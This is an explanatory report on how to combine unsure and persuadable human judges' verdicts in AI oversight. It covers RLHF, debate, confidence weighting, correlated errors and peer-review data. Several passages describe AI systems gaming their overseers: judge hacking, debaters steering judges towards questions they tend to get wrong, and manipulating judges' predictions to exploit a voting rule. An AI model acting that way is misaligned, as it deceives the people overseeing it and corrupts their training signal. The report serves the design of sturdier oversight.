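# Combining the verdicts of unsure and persuadable human judges in AI oversight

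## Human judges in AI oversight and the ways their verdicts go wrong

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. A judge reads one or more answers or arguments and gives a verdict on which answer is right, which of two is better, or what score an answer deserves. Developers use these verdicts to train a system, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. AI models do some of the judging too, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement".

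Human judges often disagree with one another and are often unsure, and many change their minds after reading a reply to the argument that first convinced them. Anyone combining their verdicts has to decide how much weight to give an unsure judge, and whether a judge who switched sides learned something or was only swayed by a more skilled arguer. Both questions get harder as AI systems come to know more than the people checking them. Researchers call the supervision of such systems scalable oversight.

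### From verdicts to a training signal

The best-known way of turning verdicts into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A preference went into the database as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each. Pairs that the contractor could not compare never entered it. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to give every clip a number, its reward, so that differences in reward predicted the contractors' choices:

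P(judge prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r(A) is the total reward of clip A. Equal rewards give a prediction of 50%, a gap of one unit gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Meanwhile the software agent practised its task, trying to maximise its predicted reward.

Under the formula, judges are unsure when two clips are about equally good and become reliable as the difference in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so the predicted preference never exceeds 95%. The model does not cover a judge who reliably prefers the worse clip.

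Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the language model GPT-3. They first trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written. A team of about 40 contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise verdicts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those verdicts, then trained the language model to score well on the reward model. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models on the verdicts of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. These models predicted the preferences of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the other contractors 69.6% of the time. A reward model evidently learns preferences that judges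 share, but agreement between judges does not show whether those preferences are good.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a program can check a model's answers, developers can train the model on the results of those checks instead of on human preferences. Human preferences matter most for qualities that are hard to check, such as style and tone.

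Some developers also collect a rough measure of confidence. *Llama 2* (2023) describes raters who graded each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". In the stronger of two settings, Meta trained the reward model to put an extra gap of 3 between the two answers' scores for the top grade, 2 and 1 for the next two, and none for the last. This made the model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner and pushed its scores towards the extremes. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the extra gap for Llama 3. The bottom grade also doesn't distinguish a judge who is sure that two answers are nearly equal from one who has no idea which is better.

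In all these cases a judge reads the answers and gives one verdict. Nobody argues back, so the data hold no changes of mind.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Both systems see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

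Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, so the judge switches to Alaska. Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. Stopping as soon as the judge felt sure could have ended the debate at the wrong moment, so Irving and colleagues let it run until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind again. Each change of mind here is reasonable, but a judge who heard a false claim about passports and could not check it might have been swayed just as much. Debate relies on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

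The procedure is attractive because the judge may need to check very little. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. She must also state how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half he picked until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A false total therefore leads to a false claim that the judge can check, but the judge must get that check right.

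In consultancy, a single AI with no opponent argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge may question it before giving a verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy to simulate the training signal from RLHF and compares it with debate. In its trials, a judge first picks one of two statements about a technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and rates their own confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then either reads a debate with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn, or questions a consultant over the same number of rounds. Afterwards the judge picks a statement again and gives a new confidence rating. The first verdict is needed to separate the effect of the arguments from what the judge already knew.

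### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one judge or occasion to the next, as when a judge misreads a line or guesses between two nearly equal answers. Collecting enough verdicts cancels it out. Systematic error is error that many judges share, so adding more judges does not remove it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models a human judge as a function that returns a probability distribution over answers for each question. If that distribution puts 60% on the right answer and 40% on the wrong one, the majority answer over many repetitions will be the right one. If the figures are reversed, more repetitions make a wrong majority more likely, and the matter can only be settled correctly through different questions.

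Shared ignorance is one source of such error. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from UK AISI's Alignment Project, gives the example of judges who grade code but cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run, so ten of them may know no more than one. Shared habits of thought are another. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists distortions long familiar to psychologists: an irrelevant extra option shifts the preference between two others, an anchor skews a numerical estimate, and people stop searching once they find something good enough. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, is about the influence of a judge's existing beliefs.

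Disagreement among judges does not show whether their errors are random or systematic. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reports that the researchers agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, with four options to choose from. Labelers who understood the task alike and tried to be consistent still disagreed, which looks like noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas pure noise would have left the averages roughly unchanged.

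Judges' errors matter more when AI systems are trained on their verdicts. A system trained for approval gains little from errors that cancel out, but it can learn to produce whatever judges reliably get wrong, which researchers call judge hacking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Trained debaters could likewise steer a debate towards questions that people tend to get wrong. In the worst case, judges who are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions would be wrong on most of the questions that debaters put to them.

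### Telling correction from persuasion

Arguments can move a judge towards the truth or away from it, so a measurement has to count both. Take a set of questions with known answers, and let *a* be the share of first verdicts that are right. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right. The misleading rate *m* is the share of initially right judges who end up wrong. Accuracy after the arguments is then

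a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

If a is the share of judges who are right at first, m is the share of those judges who then switch to the wrong answer, and c is the share of initially wrong judges who switch to the right one, then the final accuracy is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c. The first term is the share of all judges who were right and stayed right, and the second is the share who were wrong and switched to the right answer. Accuracy therefore changes by (1 − a)c − am.

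Suppose 60 of 100 judges start out right, the correction rate is 40%, and the misleading rate is 10%. Sixteen of the 40 wrong judges switch to the right answer and six of the 60 right judges switch away from it, so 70 end up right. Of the 22 switches, 16 are corrections.

If right and wrong judges both switch at a rate of 30%, 12 judges switch to the right answer and 18 switch away from it, so accuracy drops to 54%. The equal rates mean that the arguments move judges without regard to truth. Accuracy falls only because more judges started out right than wrong.

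The same two rates can look like success when most judges start out wrong. If only 40 of the 100 are right at first, 18 switch to the right answer and 12 switch to the wrong one, so accuracy rises from 40% to 46%. Equal rates move accuracy towards 50%, so a gain on questions that fool most people is weak evidence of correction. Carro and colleagues arranged their trials so that about half the judges began with the correct general belief about the subject. When exactly half of the first verdicts are right, equal rates leave accuracy unchanged, and it rises only if the correction rate is higher than the misleading rate.

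Consultancy offers a simple case in which judges switch from wrong answers to right ones at the same rate as from right to wrong. If a consultant argues for the right answer on a randomly chosen half of the questions and the judge always gives in, both rates are 50%. The judge's final accuracy is also 50%, whatever it was before.

The correction rate can exceed the misleading rate even when the arguments have no effect, because people who answer partly by luck will change some answers if they are simply asked again. If judges are right 60% of the time and their second answers are independent of their first, 60% of their wrong answers will become right (the correction rate) and 40% of their right answers will become wrong (the misleading rate), yet their accuracy will stay at 60%. A comparison group that answers twice without reading any arguments would show how many answers change by chance.

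Shi and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they combine human and AI answers. They count the questions on which a human answer would correct an AI model's error separately from those on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Panels of three raters with one form of AI help reached 64.5% accuracy, against 62.5% for panels without it. But on the questions that the AI model got wrong, the assisted panels were right only 21.8% of the time, against 36.2% for the unassisted ones. The comparison is observational, so the help may not be the whole cause of this gap.

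All these rates describe groups of verdicts on questions whose answers somebody knows. When one judge changes a verdict on an open question, it can be hard to tell whether the judge was corrected or deceived.

### The Alignment Project's questions about raters

UK AISI treats the use of human verdicts as a problem of mechanism design, which means finding rules that produce a good result even when the participants are imperfect. Its agenda assumes that the quality of an AI system's outputs is knowable in principle, that raters state preferences with or without a confidence level, and that the AI knows more about the task than the raters do.

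The agenda asks whether developers can improve alignment by weighting training signals by the raters' confidence. They could weight each rater's own verdicts, so that one given at 55% confidence counts for less than one given at 95%. Or they could give less weight to raters with poor calibration, whose stated confidence does not match how often they are right. This would require a record of each rater's verdicts on questions with known answers. The agenda also asks whether it helps to pool the weighted verdicts of several raters, and whether raters do better if they discuss their preferences before giving a rating. Giving raters more time to reflect might also help, but it would mean fewer verdicts.

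In May 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, named five bottlenecks that limit how well people can supervise AI:

- their judgements are biased and shift with the context
- they hold different values and dispute them
- they can attend to only so much and get through only so many verdicts
- they have a limited ability to think through what would have happened otherwise (counterfactual reasoning)
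- they can verify only what their own expertise lets them follow

Confidence weighting will probably help with some of these problems more than others. A tired rater may notice the lapse and report low confidence. A rater who lacks the expertise to see a flaw may feel quite sure, and so may everyone else on the panel. Where values conflict, there may be no right answer to show whether weighting corrected the verdict.

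Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Mathematics can show which weights are best under stated assumptions about judges' errors, but not whether real judges meet those assumptions. Records of scientific peer review show how experts state confidence and revise their scores after authors reply, but seldom show who was right. Debate trials can measure accuracy and both rates directly, but only on questions whose answers are already known by other means. Panel experiments can compare voting, weighted voting and discussion as ways to reach a joint verdict. Persuasion experiments show how far an argument can move people, whether or not it is true. Training runs show what an AI system learns to do when it is rewarded for a judge's approval, often with another AI model as the judge.

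## The mathematics of weighting votes by confidence

UK AISI's agenda starts from the idea that weighting answers by confidence makes combined estimates more precise. Mathematicians have proved this for judges who err independently and know their own reliability, and have worked out the exact weights. Real judges may overstate their confidence or share mistakes, and the same mathematics shows how much each of these problems worsens the combined estimate.

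### Condorcet's jury theorem

The basic result, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, concerns a panel that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. Each judge has the same probability p of being right, and the judges err independently, so one judge's error makes another's no more likely. If p is above one half, adding judges (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a panel of three, 75% in a panel of 11 and about 98% in a panel of 101.

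In a large panel, the share of right verdicts is close to p, the chance that each judge is right. If p is above one half, the majority is almost certain to be right in a large enough panel, but if p is below one half, adding judges makes a wrong majority more certain. Judges who are right 40% of the time produce a right majority 35% of the time in a panel of three and about 2% of the time in a panel of 101.

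The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reports that a very large panel of unequally reliable judges still approaches certainty if its members are better than chance on average. In a small panel, however, adding weaker judges can make the verdict less accurate. If a judge who is right 90% of the time votes with two who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

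A judge's probability of being right, p, depends on which questions one counts, and it can fall below one half. A person who is right about most code may be wrong about most code that contains a particular kind of hidden flaw. On those questions, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

The theorem also applies only if there is a right answer that does not depend on the vote, and there may be none when judges rate tone or style.

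### Log-odds weights

Giving every judge an equal vote wastes information when some judges are better than others. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability. When the judges are independent, the best rule is a weighted vote, and the weights follow from a short calculation.

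Take two answers, X and Y, that are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. If X is right, a judge with accuracy p votes for X with probability p and for Y with probability 1 − p. If Y is right, the two probabilities swap. Since the judges err independently, the probability of the whole set of votes is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Dividing the product for "X is right" by the product for "Y is right" gives the odds on X. Each vote for X multiplies these odds by that judge's p/(1 − p), and each vote for Y divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

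ln(odds on X) = (sum of w over judges for X) − (sum of w over judges for Y), where w = ln(p/(1 − p))

X is the likelier answer when the total is above zero. No rule can do better with the same votes than always choosing the likelier answer, so w is the optimal weight. A judge's weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy, so it stays the same when other judges join or leave.

| Probability of being right | Odds | Weight |
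|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

A judge with a 50% chance of being right gets no weight, and a judge at 55% gets so little that it takes 11 of them to outweigh one judge at 90%. A judge at 40% gets a negative weight, because a verdict that is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer. In practice, one might prefer to ignore such judges, since few people are wrong that consistently.

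Suppose one judge is 90% sure of X and two judges are each 60% sure of Y, and all three are exactly as reliable as they say. The vote for X contributes odds of 9. The two votes for Y contribute 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The odds on X are therefore 9/2.25 = 4, a probability of 80%, although Y has the majority.

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five judges who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best judge's weight of 2.20 is greater than the other four weights combined, so the optimal rule is to follow that judge, which gives an accuracy of 90%. An equal vote is right 82% of the time. The paper then considers a chair who is right only 60% of the time and sets the weights by how often each judge would agree with the chair. These weights are far too small, and the best judge no longer outweighs the rest, yet the panel is right 89.8%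 of the time. Rough weights do nearly as well as the optimal ones here because they rank the judges correctly and have the right signs.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove a version for questions with K options, where a judge who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, a judge who is right only 40% of the time still gets a positive weight, because guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also point out the link to the preference formula used in RLHF, in which a reward gap of one unit predicts a 73% preference for the higher-reward answer. With two options, a judge who is right 73% of the time has a weight of one.

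A judge's two possible verdicts can differ in strength as evidence, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Suppose a code reviewer approves 95% of sound programs and 60% of faulty ones. An approval multiplies the odds that the program is sound by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A rejection multiplies the odds that it is faulty by 0.40/0.05, or 8. On a logarithmic scale, the rejection should therefore count more than four times as much as the approval.

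The calculation also requires the two answers to start out equally likely. Shapley and Grofman (1984) state this condition explicitly in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. If one answer starts out more likely, one adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the total once.

### When stated confidence is wrong

The p in the formula is how often a judge is right. Stated confidence can stand in for it only if the judge is well calibrated. Suppose the judge who claims to be 90% sure of X is right only 65% of the time when claiming this. The vote for X then contributes odds of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, against 2.25 for the two votes for Y, so the probability of X is about 45%. Weighting by stated confidence still gives X a probability of 80%, which selects the less likely side and greatly overstates its probability.

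How much this matters depends on the panel. If these three judges vote on many questions with the same levels of confidence, the judge who says 90% always decides the weighted vote. If that judge is right 90% of the time, weighting raises the panel's accuracy from 79% under an equal vote to 90%. If the judge is right only 65% of the time, weighting lowers the panel's accuracy from 67% to 65%. The inflated probability may do more harm than the wrong choices if a developer uses it to decide which verdicts to keep for training or which to send to another judge.

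A recalibration curve corrects the error. It comes from giving the judges questions with known answers, grouping their verdicts by stated confidence, and calculating the share that were right in each group. If verdicts at 90% were right 65% of the time and verdicts at 60% were right 60% of the time, 90% becomes 65% and 60% stays the same before the weights are calculated. The combined verdict in the example is now Y, at 55%.

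With few verdicts in each group, it is safer to fit a smooth curve. A common form is

ln-odds of being right = a + b × ln-odds of stated confidence

A value of b below 1 means that confidence is too extreme. If a is zero and every judge has the same b, recalibration shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the same side still wins. For example, if b is 0.28, 90% becomes 65% and 60% becomes 53%. X still wins, but its probability falls from 80% to about 60%. This kind of shared overconfidence affects only how sure the panel should be. The panel can choose the wrong answer when some judges overstate their confidence more than others, or when high confidence is more inflated than low confidence.

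Fitting a separate curve for each judge takes many verdicts. If a judge has said "90%" on 20 known questions and was right on 13, the estimated accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 such verdicts, the standard error would be about three points. A single curve for the whole panel needs fewer questions from each judge but cannot correct for differences between judges. Both approaches can fail on new material, because people who are well calibrated on easy questions may not be on hard ones.

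A verdict given at 99% confidence has more than twice the weight of one given at 90%, and a verdict given at 100% has infinite weight, so one judge who claims to be certain would outvote any number of less certain judges. Recalibration normally removes the problem, because some verdicts given at 100% turn out to be wrong, which brings their recalibrated confidence below 100%. Without a recalibration curve, a developer can cap the confidence used to calculate the weight.

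### Shared errors and the effective number of judges

Suppose, as before, that the first judge's 90% is really 65%, but that the two judges for Y read the same summary and always vote alike. Their two votes then count as one, with odds of 1.5 instead of 2.25. The odds on X become 1.86/1.5, or 1.24, so X is again the more likely answer, at 55%. Correcting the calibration but counting both votes for Y would have wrongly favored Y.

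Voting in secret doesn't make judges independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes influence between voters, which secrecy can prevent, from common causes that act on all of them, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a noisy room. Judges in a debate all read the same arguments, so if one of them has fallen for a misleading passage, others probably have too.

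A standard formula from statistics expresses the loss. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance v, has a variance of v/n. If each pair of measurements has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to the variance for some smaller number of independent measurements gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

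Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With r = 0.3, seven judges are equivalent to 7/2.8, or 2.5, independent ones, twenty to 3.0, and a hundred to 3.3. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the same formula for a decision-maker who consults several experts.

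A rough way to apply this to a weighted vote is to multiply the sum of the weights by the effective number and divide by n. Suppose seven judges, each right 70% of the time, all choose X. If they err independently, the probability that X is correct is 99.7%. With r = 0.3, it is about 89%. Like recalibration with a common b, this scaling changes the panel's confidence but not its choice.

The loss can be large for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were only as informative as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same individual weaknesses erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items.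 Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

Kohli's estimate for people is higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges out of ten, which implies an average correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16. Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, so the procedure could not detect whether two particular people had the same habits. It also counted the majority's answer as right, which hid any mistake that most of the 100 shared. The real correlation among human judges may well be higher, especially on questions beyond their expertise.

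More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared AI judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

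The effective number measures how much an average varies, but not whether that average is near the truth. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%. The models from the three strongest companies had reached 93% by themselves.

An average correlation can also hide a group of judges who make the same mistakes. In another test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on chosen pairs, so that judges known to be swayed by the order of the answers had chosen the wrong one. With 20% of labels reversed, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Anyone relying on the effective number would have thought the panel was improving, even though only 79% of the majority verdicts were right among pairs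 on which at least three quarters of the judges agreed.

Shared errors also limit accuracy. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where the evidence misleads people. Each judge is then right 62% of the time overall. A very large panel gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%. If the judges were independent and each right 62% of the time, the panel's accuracy would approach 100%, by Condorcet's theorem. The average correlation in this example is only 0.11, so even a weak correlation can rule out certainty.

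### The surprisingly popular rule

A confidence-weighted vote can mislead even when the judges are independent and perfectly calibrated, because each judge's confidence includes background knowledge that they all share. Suppose three judges know only that three quarters of answers of a certain kind are wrong. Each votes "wrong" with 75% confidence, which is exactly right. Adding their log-odds multiplies their odds, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96% confidence, although the panel knows no more than any one judge, because the calculation counts the same background knowledge three times.

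Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people both to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. Their rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, whether or not it has a majority.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect many others to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The average predicted vote for yes is therefore higher than the actual vote, so the rule selects no.

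To show why confidence cannot serve the same purpose, Prelec and colleagues constructed two idealised questions with perfectly rational respondents. The second asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
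| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for both questions, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The questions differ in the background knowledge people bring to them. In the model, people start out thinking that Philadelphia is somewhat likely to be a capital and that Columbia is not. Someone who knew these starting odds could remove them from each judge's confidence and count them once. Someone who didn't could use the respondents' predictions of the vote instead. Respondents know how many people would vote yes if yes were right and how many would if no were right, but they don't know which is right, so their predictions fall between the two figures. Because an answer always gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, the true answer gets more votes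 than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions (which dermatologists classed as benign or malignant) and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The reduction in errors was largest on state capitals, at 48%, and only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split.

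With the artworks, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a shared assumption. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tend to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, an individual professional had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to put a work above $30,000 from 50% to about 25%.

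Later results are weaker. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) applied the rule to events that had not yet happened. Among students forecasting American football games, the rule was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. It did slightly better than a majority vote among the students who scored best on a football quiz (60.2% against 59.0%) and among basketball enthusiasts (67.3% against 65.9%). In forecasts of the 2018 US elections, it did better among people who had passed a knowledge test (82.7% against 79.6%) but worse among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable (71.8% against 77.3%).

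The rule needs a minority who know the answer and realise that others do not. Software reviewers who notice a subtle flaw might well expect their colleagues to miss it, and their predictions would then help to overturn a mistaken approval. If nobody notices the flaw, the rule cannot correct the mistake. Prelec and colleagues likewise note that the rule finds the answer that best fits what people know, which may still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

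Predictions can also be manipulated. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict that few others will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward accurate predictions and honest answers. In a debate, an AI system could also change the judges' predictions by convincing them that "most people fall for the other side's argument", without giving any evidence about the question.

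Ai and colleagues prove that, for panels of AI judges, a version of the rule is on average no better than a majority vote. This version estimates the judges' predictions from how often the models agree, instead of asking for them. In their basic model, the judges err independently, no judge does worse than guessing, and randomly shuffling the options removes any shared leaning towards one of them. The rule was meant to correct such leanings, so it has little to correct here. Kohli's results suggest that real AI judges often do share mistakes, but because the proof assumes independent errors, it doesn't show whether the rule would fix them.

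### Estimating reliability without known answers

Known answers are hard to obtain, and the questions that matter most in AI oversight may have none. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates judges' reliability from their verdicts alone. It starts with provisional answers, usually the majority's, and scores each judge against them. It then recalculates the probability of every answer, giving more weight to judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. The full version estimates each judge's error rate separately for each possible right answer, so it can handle a reviewer whose rejections are stronger evidence than their approvals.

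It may seem surprising that this can work at all. With two options, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Three judges give three such rates, which is enough to solve for three unknown accuracies. If the judges agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so one has to assume that the panel is better than chance.)

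The formula holds only if the judges err independently. Suppose two judges are right 60% of the time and always vote alike because they share a misconception. A third, who errs independently of them, is right 80% of the time and agrees with them on 56% of questions. Solving the equations gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the first two judges and 56% for the third. The best judge gets almost no weight because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Using more questions would not help, since it would only give more precise estimates of the same rates of agreement.

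Kohli found a mild version of this in practice. On the 1,000 items where the majority of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time. On another set it beat the majority, 89.5% to 88.7%. Using known answers to weight each judge by accuracy alone helped little, giving 72.2% on the first set. Weights that also accounted for the correlations between judges improved accuracy on one set and reduced it on another. When judges share most of their errors, there is little independent information for any weighting to use.

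### What the data must supply

Applying these results to human judges requires knowing how often verdicts at each level of stated confidence are right. First and second verdicts need separate figures, since an argument can make people surer without making them more accurate. If judges are right equally often when they say 90% and when they say 60%, recalibration gives all their verdicts the same weight, and the weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote. UK AISI's proposal to weight each rater's own verdicts therefore depends on discrimination, meaning that raters are right more often when they are more confident.

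Measuring the correlation of errors requires several judges to answer the same questions, with the right answers known. The number of questions need not be very large. Kohli's estimates of the effective number settled after about 200 items, and Hossain and colleagues chose between voting rules with about 100 trusted labels. But the questions have to include the kinds that tend to mislead people, or the correlation will look lower than it is.

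The formulas use one fixed verdict per judge, but judges in a debate or a review often change theirs. A changed verdict should get positive weight only if such changes end at the right answer more often than at the wrong one, which depends on the correction rate, the misleading rate and how many judges were right at first. Changes can also be correlated. Ten judges who switch after reading the same rebuttal may all have responded to the same sentence, in which case their switches provide little more evidence than one switch would.

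## Peer review data on disagreement and stated confidence

Machine-learning conferences have produced a large public record of people judging technical arguments. Several volunteer reviewers read each submitted paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, score it and rate their own confidence. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of papers it rejects. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected 46,748 reviews of 11,672 papers from the 2025 conference.

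Reviewers are in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, because the authors know more about their work than the reviewers do and argue for one verdict. Reviewers also work under time pressure. At ICLR 2025, their activity peaked in the last two days before the deadline.

The main difference is that peer review has no correct scores to check reviewers against. A score combines opinions about whether a paper's claims are true, new and important. Peer review data therefore cannot be used to measure reviewers' accuracy, calibration, or correction and misleading rates. They can show how much judges of the same argument differ and what correlates with high confidence. Reviewers can also read each other's reviews before settling on their final scores, so those scores are not independent. Authors write for reviewers in general, whereas an AI system in training can adapt to the same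 judges over many thousands of verdicts.

### Two committees for the same paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews the papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers at random into two groups, and had a committee from each group review every chosen paper. Authors knew about the test and answered both sets of reviews. Reviewers did not know which papers had a duplicate, but area chairs did.

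*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the test with 10% of a much larger pool of submissions. This time neither the reviewers nor the area chairs were told about it.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
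| Authors withdrew the paper after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Committees reached opposite decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite decisions expected from random acceptance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 disagreement rate of 23.0% includes the withdrawn papers as agreements. Without them, the rate is 26.6%. Some allowance for withdrawals is reasonable because authors tend to withdraw papers with bad reviews, which both committees would probably have rejected.

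The committees disagreed on a quarter of papers, but they agreed mostly on rejections. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For 2014, this last figure is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 of the duplicated papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%.

Annual submissions had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of this, but they did find that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. One committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or a special mention and the other recommended 25, with only three in common.

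On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. These papers make up 12% of all disagreements. Someone who saw only one committee would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

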